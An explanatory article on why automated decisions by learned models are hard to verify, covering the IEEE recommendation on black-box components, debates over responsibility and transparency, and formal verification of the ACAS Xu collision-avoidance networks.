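# Black-box algorithms and unverifiable automated decisions: transparency, traceability and correction after the fact

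## What makes an automated decision hard to verify

An automated decision is a choice that a computer system makes, or largely settles, from data about a person or situation, such as whether a bank lends, a car brakes, or a family keeps its benefits. Such systems long followed rules that programmers had written, but many now contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from a training procedure that fits it to data. Learned components can do things that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as recognising a person in a photograph, but they are much harder to check before anyone relies on them. This difficulty contributes to a dispute among engineers and regulators over how much the makers of a system should have to show in advance, and how much can wait for monitoring and repair once the system is in use.

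### A written rule and a learned component

A programmer automating small-loan approvals for a lender could write this rule: approve if the applicant's monthly income is at least four times the monthly repayment and the applicant has missed no payment in the past two years; otherwise refuse. Anyone who can read the rule can check it. A reviewer can object to the number four, ask what happens to people with irregular incomes, and see at once that nobody with a recent missed payment will get a loan.

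The lender could instead collect 50,000 old loans, each with twenty facts about the borrower and a note of whether the borrower repaid, and train a neural network on them. A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, give the general form of the training problem. Let xᵢ stand for the facts about borrower i, zᵢ for what that borrower did, and Φ for all the weights together. Training looks for the Φ that makes this total as small as possible:

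Σᵢ loss( f(xᵢ, Φ), zᵢ )

The loss measures how far the network's output f(xᵢ, Φ) lies from the recorded outcome. Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in small steps that reduce the total loss. A modest network with twenty inputs, two layers of fifty units and one output has 3,550 weights, not counting some constant terms. No single weight has a meaning that a reviewer could dispute in the way they could dispute the number four.

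The network only estimates the risk of default. The lender still has to choose a cut-off, such as refusing anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 5 per cent. Winter and colleagues insist on separating the prediction, which should reflect reality without distortion, from the decision, which depends on a goal that somebody chose.

### Three sources of opacity

For most people who deal with it, a neural network is a black box. They can observe its inputs and outputs, but how it turns one into the other is secret or too complex to follow. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), traced this opacity to three sources. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a lender hides its model from competitors or from applicants who might exploit it. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most borrowers cannot read code or statistics. The third is the scale and complexity of the learned function,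 which does not work the way people reason, including specialists.

Disclosure removes the secrecy, at least for those who get to see the model. Unskilled readers cannot use what is disclosed without training or an expert to act on their behalf. Disclosure also does little about scale and complexity. An expert who has all 3,550 weights and all 50,000 records can recompute any decision and still be unable to put into words what separates approved cases from refused ones.

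Researchers disagree about whether learned models are "black boxes". Winter and colleagues, from an Austrian certification company and the University of Linz, call them white boxes because a developer can trace every calculation down to the last bit. They concede that the number of operations can put the process as a whole beyond human understanding. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in practice and in principle. Much of this disagreement is over terminology. A developer who can repeat a calculation may still not understand why it produces its result, and a reviewer lacks that understanding.

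Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that even designers with full access to the training process do not fully understand how the weights evolve. The result is sensitive to the random starting weights and to the data, and each step feeds back into the next. A lender that trained two networks on the same records, but from different starting weights, could get different decisions for some applicants. Because these properties are part of how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their argument is conceptual, so it supports little more than that possibility.

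Even a lender with an inscrutable model can disclose what kind of data it trained the model on, its main design choices, and how its errors fall across groups of applicants, so inscrutability does not excuse publishing nothing. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that the debate overstates technical opacity and neglects deliberate opacity. Firms defend secrecy by citing trade secrets or the risk that applicants will game the system, but secrecy can also hide errors and bias. Where errors fall unevenly across groups, Cofone and Strandburg propose a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the lender could try to rebut. They would also vary the disclosure by audience, because applicants, competitors and the general public use the information differently. With error figures, an outsider can see how often the decisions go wrong and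 for whom, but still cannot tell how the model reached any one decision.

### Too many cases to test

Winter and colleagues point out that certainty about a true black box would require testing every possible input. If the twenty facts about each borrower are all yes/no answers, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applicants, and a computer that runs a thousand tests a second can test them all in about seventeen and a half minutes. With 100 yes/no answers, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, possible applicants, and testing them all would take some 40 trillion years even at a billion tests a second. Real inputs allow even more combinations, because an income or a camera image can take far more than two values.

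Ordinary software can have just as many inputs, but its reviewers can read the code and work out how it treats whole groups of applicants. A rule about missed payments, for example, determines the outcome for every applicant who has missed one. Reviewers can seldom do this with learned components, although engineers have proved particular properties of some small networks. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, note that small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, and that typically no formal theory guarantees the behaviour. A tester who sees a sound decision on one applicant can therefore infer little about another who earns slightly more.

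So testers use samples. The lender sets aside 10,000 old loans that played no part in training, finds that the network gets 400 of them wrong, and reports an error rate of 4 per cent, give or take about 0.4 of a percentage point. This is a statistical form of predictive guarantee, which is a justified claim, made before use, about how the system will behave. It doesn't guarantee that the network will be right about any particular applicant. It also assumes that future applicants will resemble past ones, and a recession can change that, which engineers call drift. The sample also leaves out everyone the lender refused, because nobody knows how they would have behaved.

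A system can also do well on tests for the wrong reason. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies, that answered "wolf" solely because of snow in the background. It would have scored well on test photographs with the same pattern of snow.

### No full statement of the right answer

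Even a complete test can identify mistakes only if there is a specification, an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. Without one, the lender's seventeen and a half minutes of testing produce only a list of 1,048,576 approvals and refusals.

Lacking an agreed definition of a correct decision is a separate problem from having too many possible inputs to test. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, far too many to test, but everyone agrees on the right sum for each pair, and engineers can prove the circuit correct. There is no such agreement in lending about who is creditworthy. The word could mean someone who will repay in full, or someone who will repay without going short of food, and both depend on future events. Commercial credit scores give some idea of the room for disagreement. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 records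 in which 29 per cent of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points among the three major US credit bureaus, though differences between the bureaus' files might account for part of the gap.

Carmakers face the same problem with perception. ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics, assumes that engineers specify each component completely and verify it against that specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) uses pedestrian recognition to show why this is difficult. Rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", so people also need examples. A training set supplies examples, but it can't replace a specification because it doesn't define what should happen in cases outside it. Training doesn't verify the component either, because it fits the component to those same examples. As a result, perception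 is not fully verifiable and tests of it are generally incomplete, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021).

Partial specifications still help. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that software can reject some false detections by requiring that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall. Engineers can also write exact requirements for the training data and check the data against them. A lender could require that a higher income never lower an applicant's score, all else being equal. Such rules may reduce performance. Winter and colleagues imagine banning a Go-playing program from making "silly" moves, one of which might have won the game. A lender may accept some loss of performance, since some of its rules serve fairness rather than accuracy.

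### Verification, assurance and two kinds of transparency

Verifying a system means showing, by proof or by test, that it meets its specification. If the specification is partial, the verification is also partial, and engineers turn to the broader idea of assurance, which is justified confidence, based on stated arguments and evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use. Kapusta and colleagues link assurance to a defined scope and to the absence of unacceptable risk, because they hold that no system is entirely free of risk.

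Engineers commonly set out the grounds in an assurance case. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) describes this as a structured argument in which one party tries to assure another that the evidence warrants a claim about a system. The lender's main claim might be that its network is fit to decide loans under £5,000 to adults in Britain. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the predictions are wrong about equally often in every age group, and test results and data audits would support those. A regulator can then challenge any step in the argument, perhaps by asking what the lender knows about the people it refused. An assurance case falls short of proof because new facts can always defeat it.

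Transparency means that a particular group of people can get the information they need about a system. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide it into two kinds. Machine transparency covers the system's internal workings and output, while assurance transparency covers the human decisions around the system, from design to use. Kapusta and colleagues emphasise evidence, arguing that testers, operators and senior officials must be able to see how developers justify their claims and which data they used. A lender can offer one kind of transparency without the other, for example by publishing all of its model's weights but no test results, or by keeping the weights secret but showing an auditor its tests, data records and approvals. For a sizeable neural network, the test records would probably be more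 useful to a regulator than the weights.

An explanation says why a system produced a particular output. Guidotti and colleagues require it to be both an accurate stand-in for the system and comprehensible to people, but these requirements conflict when the function is complex. "We refused you because of a missed payment" is easy to understand, but it may leave out most of what affected the score. Winter and colleagues warn that an argument can be convincing without being true.

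Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how people built a system and how it worked at a given time. For a refused loan, that means knowing which version of the network ran, what data it received, what cut-off applied and who had approved it. Some of this information comes from a log, a record of events that the system writes automatically while it runs. A log can show what happened without showing why. Burr and Leslie complain that traceability and similar methods arrive "a moment too late", after designers have made the choices that matter. This is a fair objection to relying on records alone, but an applicant who disputes a refusal will need the records however carefully the designers worked.

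### Six ethical concerns

*The Ethics of Algorithms* (Mittelstadt et al., 2016) sorts the moral risks of such systems into six concerns, three of them about evidence. Evidence is inconclusive when it supports only a probability. For example, a lender may refuse a woman because one in ten borrowers like her defaults, though she might have repaid. Evidence is inscrutable when nobody can follow the link from data to conclusion, so that even the lender's staff cannot tell her which of her twenty answers led to the refusal. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* says it is reasonable to expect this link to be intelligible, but that nobody can take this for granted given the complexity and scale of many AI systems. Evidence is misguided when the data are bad. If her file lists a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, the lender can get the wrong answer from a correct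 calculation.

Two more concerns can arise even where the evidence is sound. Outcomes may be unfair. For example, a lender that never asks about ethnicity may still turn away one community more often than others because it uses postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. This can happen without a black box. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that screened applicants to a London medical school in the 1970s and 1980s and marked down women and ethnic minorities, whom it identified from surnames and places of birth. Effects may also be transformative, meaning that they change how people understand and arrange their lives. Once every lender uses the same kind of score, for example, borrowers begin to plan their spending around it, and employers or landlords may read a low score as a sign of bad character.

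The remaining concern is traceability, a term Mittelstadt and colleagues use to cover responsibility as well as records. If the applicant loses a house because of a wrongful refusal, the fault might lie with the bureau that supplied her file, the firm that trained the network or the manager who set the cut-off at 5 per cent. Without good records, each can blame the others.

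## The IEEE recommendation on black-box components, 2016–2019

The IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) was an early attempt to say what engineers owe the public when they build with parts they cannot fully inspect. Volunteers in a programme of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body with over 400,000 members, published it as a draft for public comment in December 2016. They revised it in December 2017 and again for a first full edition in March 2019. The guidance is not binding, and its contributors offered it as expert opinion, not as IEEE's official position.

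All three versions contain a short passage headed "Use of black-box components". Under it, technologists should be able to describe what their systems will do, using transparent and traceable standards. These descriptions should be predictive as far as possible, but the nature of the systems might require them to be "more retrospective and mitigation oriented". A lender using a neural network, for example, should say beforehand how often the network will be wrong and for whom. If it can't, it should be able to reconstruct the network's decisions later and limit the damage. The IEEE committee compares such records to an aircraft's flight data recorder. If the process is still opaque, the committee wants engineers to find "indirect means" of validating results and detecting harm. The lender might have staff reassess a sample of refused applications from scratch.

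### What the committee changed

The 2017 revision appeared in the IEEE Global Initiative's chapter *Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design*. The 2019 wording is in the first edition of the whole work, *Ethically Aligned Design*.

| Point in the passage | December 2016 | December 2017 | March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers probably cannot guarantee | Operation exactly as intended in every possible circumstance | Same | Operation as intended |
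| Responsibility for errors and harms | Remains with the people who design, build, test and use the system | Same | No statement |
| Mitigation strategies | Required "where possible" | Required | Required |
| Explainable AI | No mention | Suggests preferring methods that produce it | No mention |
| "Extraordinary caution" with opaque components | Yes | Yes | No |
| Documentation and audits | No | No | Yes |
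| Access to remedy | No | No | Yes |
| Ethical due diligence before deployment | No | No | Yes |

The statement on human responsibility and the call for extraordinary caution date from the first draft. The 2017 revision added explainable AI, systems built to give reasons or other reliable information about the basis of their conclusions. It also removed "where possible" from the duty to mitigate. An engineer who found no way to limit a harm could still have followed the 2016 recommendation, but would not meet the later wording and arguably should not release the system.

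The 2019 cuts are harder to interpret. The same edition calls on governments and industry to settle who is legally responsible for harm, so the deletion does not prove that IEEE's volunteers had stopped holding people responsible. Its general principles also require that the basis of a decision "always be discoverable", which is hard to reconcile with a passage that accepts some opacity. But an engineer who reads only the page on black boxes no longer finds a warning against using them lightly.

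In exchange, the new wording gives that engineer duties that somebody else can check. An auditor can establish whether a company kept documentation or offered a route to remedy, but not easily whether its staff felt cautious enough. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer, had asked for unbiased third-party checks in a comment in the IEEE Global Initiative's *EADv2 Feedback*, writing that self-regulation had failed in banking, carmaking and other industries. The new wording only partly meets his request, since it doesn't say who should carry out the audits. A neighbouring recommendation, present since 2016, does call for an independent international body to assess products at deployment and as they change.

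### The argument in numbered steps

The committee doesn't set out its reasoning formally. A fair reconstruction of the 2016 and 2017 versions is:

1. Developers cannot guarantee that a system with learned components will operate exactly as intended in every possible circumstance.
2. So no description written in advance can cover everything the system will do.
3. Records, detection and mitigation after release can deal with what the description leaves out.
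4. So where prediction falls short, standards may rely on records, detection and mitigation.

The first premise is true of most learned components, although engineers have proved certain properties of a small aircraft network. But it is also true of most other software, so it gives no special reason to exempt learned components from prediction, unless they are so much harder to predict that this changes what a standard can reasonably require.

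The second step follows from the first, but it establishes less than it may seem to, because a description that leaves some cases open can still include substantial guarantees. Suppose a benefits agency uses a neural network to adjust payments. Its programmers could add an ordinary rule that blocks any cut of more than 10 per cent until an official approves it. This is a bounded guarantee. If the rule works and the official does the job properly, it limits what the network can do, and a reviewer can check it without understanding the network's weights. The agency could also give a statistical guarantee in the form of a tested error rate. Both possibilities are obscured in the 2019 wording, which drops "exactly" and "in every possible circumstance" and leaves only the claim that developers cannot guarantee operation as intended.

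The third step, correction after the fact, is the most important and the least defended. It works only if someone can detect the harm, trace it to the system and repair it. Detection fails when nobody learns the right answer, as with the loan applicants who were refused but would have repaid. Tracing can fail even when the victims know they have been harmed. The 2017 chapter cites a case in Idaho, where the state health department used flawed algorithmic systems to cut disabled people's benefits and refused to disclose the basis of its decisions, calling it a trade secret. The recipients had to go to court, which ruled that the department had violated their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible, even though people expect an account of what happened.

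A standard may therefore replace prediction with monitoring only if someone has shown, before release, that the likely harms can be detected, traced and repaired, and showing this itself requires prediction.

### What slow detection costs

Some invented figures make the condition concrete. The benefits agency's system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, and nobody notices for 180 days. The expected number of wrong decisions is:

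1,000 × 0.02 × 180 = 3,600

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of this total is about 59, so the true figure would very probably lie between 3,480 and 3,720. An agency that had measured the 2 per cent rate beforehand could have predicted quite closely how many people it would wrong, without being able to identify any of them.

The three factors multiply, so halving any of them halves the total. Detection after 30 days would leave 600 wrong decisions. A trial limited to 50 decisions a day would leave 180, even with the full delay. The agency also has much control over the delay. If officials fully rechecked ten randomly chosen decisions a day, they would have checked 600 after two months and could expect to find about twelve errors.

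This kind of checking also catches mistakes in the forecast, including those caused by changes after release, which earlier testing couldn't have revealed. Suppose the error rate was 0.5 per cent in testing but rose to 2 per cent in use because the claimants differed from the people in the test sample. The agency would have expected 900 errors in 180 days and got 3,600. In the two-month check, officials would have expected three errors and found around twelve, enough to prompt an investigation.

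If each wrong decision underpays someone by £200, the agency can repay the £720,000 with interest, but it can't give people back the months they spent short of money. If one wrong decision in a hundred leads to irreversible harm, such as a death after a sick person loses support, the expected number of such cases is 36, and no later refund or apology reduces it. Even if the agency found the fault after one day, it would already have made twenty wrong decisions, with roughly a one-in-five chance of irreversible harm. Monitoring would then protect only later claimants. Protecting the first day's claimants depends on what the agency did before release, such as testing the system, limiting its powers or starting with very few cases.

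### Inscrutability as a choice

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) rejects the idea that developers must accept inscrutable systems. He argues that people can always understand software at a higher level than its mechanics. They can ask what its designers wanted it to do, which alternatives they rejected and why they thought it fit for the purpose, and they can measure its inputs, outputs and results. Kroll calls it malpractice for a company to field a system without being able to answer such questions. Treating the results as unforeseeable, like a kind of pollution, "pre-apologizes" for the system's failures, he says. He points out that doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but society still punishes those who fall below a standard of care.

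One of Kroll's examples shows how much a developer can do in advance. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. The correlation could be strong, but good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could borrow a suit. Kroll says that a proper review should reject such a model. Reviewers need to know that clothing affects the score, but they can find that out by experiment without following every calculation. Cynthia Rudin, another computer scientist, goes further, arguing that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read.

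The 2019 edition lists Kroll's paper as further reading on black boxes, and according to the next entry, a lack of transparency often results from human decisions. The committee still kept its concession to examining systems after the fact. That position is more compatible with Kroll's than his tone suggests. Knowing why a lender chose a network is not enough to predict how it will treat the next unusual applicant, and Kroll accepts that learned systems are generally hard to understand mechanically. He also regards measuring a system in use as the only way to manage changes in the world that undermine a model's assumptions.

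His objection does mean that a company can't skip the design review and then cite the IEEE passage to blame "the nature of" the technology when something goes wrong. The 2019 requirement of due diligence before deployment supports the same conclusion, although the committee left it to a future international standard or, failing that, to each corporation to define what due diligence involves.

### Who answers for the errors

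The sentence the committee cut in 2019 left responsibility with the people who design, build, test and use a system, a claim that some philosophers deny. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine hands control to the operator by explaining in the manual what to expect. The operator is then responsible for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. This division fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery, because neither of them can predict what it will do.

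Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses a meeting at heavy cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but the system learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors along the way. Nobody had enough control over this one. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

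Many learned components stop learning before release, which restores some control because engineers can test the same version that the public will use. A developer can also be responsible for releasing a system without being responsible for everything it does. Matthias allows for this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling the lifts without properly warning of their dangers. In Kroll's view, somebody always judged the system fit for its use and can be asked to justify that judgement.

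Matthias also argues that a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" is no guarantee against errors, and so is no use in settling responsibility. He is right that it can't show who should answer for the executive's lost half-hour. But the benefits agency that expects twenty wrong decisions a day knows before releasing the system that it will wrong people. That knowledge seems enough to create a duty to look for those people and put things right, even if no official deserves blame for any one case.

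Victims can also receive compensation while it is unclear who is to blame. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The access to remedy that the committee added in 2019 could work this way. But it is a poor substitute for the deleted sentence if the aim is to make developers careful, because a company that doesn't pay for its own errors has less reason to prevent them.

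### Whether people meet the same standard

Judges, doctors and loan officers are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of algorithms apply a double standard. People give reasons for their decisions, but often don't know what moved them. They cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors. They also quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed young applicant than for an unshaven one. They argue that if we accept everyday reasons from a judge, we should accept similar reasons from a machine.

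Zerilli and colleagues single out the sentence on explainable AI in the 2017 IEEE text, arguing that no human decision-maker can reveal "the cognitive processes leading to" a conclusion. Their quotation omits the words "and/or salient bases for". Under the committee's full wording, an account of the main factors behind a decision would have been enough, which is close to what Zerilli and colleagues themselves recommend. Their criticism applies better to a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which recommended delaying the use of deep neural networks in some high-impact decisions until the networks could produce thorough explanations.

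Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think that people demand more from algorithms than from people because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society. That would explain the double standard without showing that it is unjustified.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, defends stricter treatment of AI on other grounds. Human thought is opaque in ways that are fairly stable and similar from person to person, and long experience has taught people what to expect of it. AI systems change quickly and are built from many different datasets for many different aims, so their hidden processes may produce new kinds of error, including discrimination that nobody knows to look for. Hill gives little evidence of how often this happens, but the argument matters for monitoring because officials who check for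 familiar kinds of unfairness may miss new ones. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, but only in two kinds of situation.

Zerilli and colleagues reply to a related worry, that one algorithm can affect millions of people, by pointing out that a supreme court can too. They would set the standard according to the stakes, whoever or whatever makes the decision. For low stakes they would accept accreditation, such as a certificate issued before purchase. For high stakes, such as parole or medical screening, they want certification combined with periodic checks of actual performance, which they call the "Rolls Royce standard". The IEEE passage presents retrospection as the fallback when prediction is no longer possible, whereas Zerilli and colleagues treat checks in use as the more demanding requirement. Both can be right, since a certificate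 may rest on weak evidence and people may be harmed before a system has built up a good record in use.

### Recent arguments about monitoring

Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, recalls a point that the philosopher Paul Humphreys made about thirty years ago, when he connected neural networks with older debates about computer simulation. He argued that an inscrutable model can still be a useful source of knowledge. If so, a system's results may be better evidence than its weights. This favours monitoring over prediction wherever someone can observe and score the results, as when a lender learns which of its approved borrowers default.

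Stein and Raidl argue that some opacity may be irreducible, which further supports monitoring. If they are right, a rule that bars a system's release until developers can explain everything about it might bar it permanently, however well it performs. Regulators could still require tests, limits on what the system may do and checks while it is in use.

However, Kapusta and colleagues warned in 2025 that small input changes can cause chaotic responses, which limits what a good record can prove. Even a long run of sound decisions may be little evidence of how the system will handle a case that differs slightly from all the earlier ones. A record gathered in one setting also cannot provide assurance for a setting where the system has not yet been used.

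Cofone and Strandburg's 2026 argument about deliberate secrecy extends to monitoring, because the company that holds the logs usually decides who examines them. Regularly disclosing error rates to an outside body would help if that body uses them. Kroll warns that a system can stay opaque even when the necessary data are available, because the authorities fail to act on them.

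## A collision-avoidance network with proved properties

Developers can partly guarantee how some small learned components will behave, although the IEEE committee doubted that they could do this for a system containing such components. The best-known case is a set of neural networks that advise an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that some properties of these networks hold for every input in a stated range, and found others that fail.

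### Forty-five small networks

The networks come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of a new airborne collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft hardware could hold it. Engineers then trained neural networks that take up less than three megabytes to replace the table. They could compare each output with the table's answer, while a lender predicting defaults has no such answer to compare with.

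Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its inputs are five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft, or intruder; the angle θ to the intruder; the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own; and the two speeds, v_own and v_int. Each network has six hidden layers, with 300 units in total, and about 13,000 weights. Its outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, which means the aircraft can keep its course, and a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

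Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still fail at an input between the simulated ones, so only a proof can cover every input.

### Ten properties and their results

Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. The score for "clear of conflict" should then stay low:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145, v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1,500

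Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and coming towards the aircraft. The network should not advise "clear of conflict":

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ score(clear of conflict) is not the lowest

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one.

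| Property | Networks | Holds | Fails | No verdict | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Close and head-on: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Close behind a slower intruder: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
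| 5. Near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
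| 10. Far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Of the 171 combinations of network and property, the property was proved in 130 and failed in 36, and the check timed out in five. Almost all the failures involved property 2. The developers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The property may have been badly chosen, or the developers may have been too forgiving. Verification can't settle this, because it only checks whether a network satisfies the property as written.

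The failure of property 8 reflected a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table, and the plan was to retrain the network. In this case, the proof tool confirmed a fault that simulations had already found.

The proofs also don't show that following the network's advice avoids collisions, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. In property 3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet a second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. A turn of three degrees a second would hardly help by then. The property rules out one piece of bad advice, but a network could satisfy it and still give its first warning much too late.

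### How a verifier works

A verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the stated range whose output breaks the property. If it can show that there is none, the property holds. Many current tools work roughly like this:

1. The engineer gives a range for each input, which together form a box, and states what would count as a violation. For property 3 the box contains the close, head-on encounters, and the violation is a lowest score for "clear of conflict".
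2. The verifier calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take anywhere in the box, one layer at a time. If a unit computes 2a − 3b, and a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the result lies between −3 and 2. The unit then applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so its output lies between 0 and 2.
3. If the bounds on the final scores leave no room for a violation, the proof is complete.
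4. If they do leave room, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and splits the problem in two. In one case x ≥ 0 and the ReLU simply outputs x. In the other x ≤ 0 and it outputs 0. Each case has tighter bounds, and the verifier goes back to step 2 with both.

The process stops when the verifier has excluded every case, has found a real counterexample or has run out of time.

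Bounds calculated this way are safe but can be much too wide. Take a toy network that computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1. The true value of y is always 0. Simple interval bounds treat the two terms separately, each lying between 0 and 1, and give:

lowest y = 0 − 1 = −1, highest y = 1 − 0 = 1

The calculation treats the two terms as independent, although both come from the same x. A verifier that relied on it could not even prove that y ≤ 0.5001. Splitting the range of x into smaller pieces tightens the bounds, but slowly. Two halves give bounds of −0.5 to 0.5, and a hundred pieces give −0.01 to 0.01. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, a hundred pieces per input would make ten billion boxes.

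Carrying formulas through the network works better than carrying bare numbers. Since x is never negative here, ReLU(x) = x, so y = x − x = 0 exactly. If x could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, no single formula for ReLU(x) would cover the whole range. Splitting the range into two cases would resolve this, with y = x − x for the positive half and y = 0 − 0 for the negative half.

Splitting on every ReLU in an ACAS Xu network could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex algorithm avoids most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities. It keeps a trial value for every unit, lets some of those values temporarily break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split on only about a tenth of the units. Property 3 needed 52,080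 splits across 42 networks. On eight simpler test queries, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three with a limit of four hours per query, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### What NP-completeness means here

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem, deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed input quickly by running the network on it once. But no known method finds such an input quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

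The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of this kind has many clauses, each requiring that at least one of three statements be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute whether a clause is satisfied:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

Each clause equals 1 if any of its three terms is true and 0 if none is. An input that makes every clause equal 1 solves the puzzle. Such puzzles are known to be hard, and a verifier that was fast on all networks could solve all of them quickly.

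The result concerns the worst case, so some networks can still be verified, as the ACAS Xu proofs show. Trained networks may also be much easier to verify than ones built to encode puzzles. But a developer can't count on getting an answer in time for the next, larger network, which is a problem for a regulator who wants to require proof before release.

### Where verification stands

Verification tools have improved a great deal. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 queries in an expanded ACAS Xu set, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The set includes the five combinations on which Reluplex had timed out. The property held in 139 queries and failed in 47.

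The main track of the 2026 contest had 3,373 queries, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The entrants vote on which problems go into the main track, so the 94 per cent isn't an estimate for neural networks in general.

The largest network in either contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times the size of an ACAS Xu network. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about it, but only 125 of 200 queries about two vision transformers, a more complicated type of network, with roughly 70,000 parameters each. A network's design and the width of the input range can affect how hard it is to verify more than its number of parameters does.

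Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One set of networks in the 2026 contest classifies small photographs, and the verifier has to show that changing the pixel values by up to a given amount cannot alter the answer. For changes of up to 2/255 of the full range, one network was right on 83.5 per cent of test photographs, and the verifier could certify 66 per cent. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, was right on 57.2 per cent, and the verifier could certify 35.5 per cent. Both networks make too many errors for use in an aircraft, even with these proofs.

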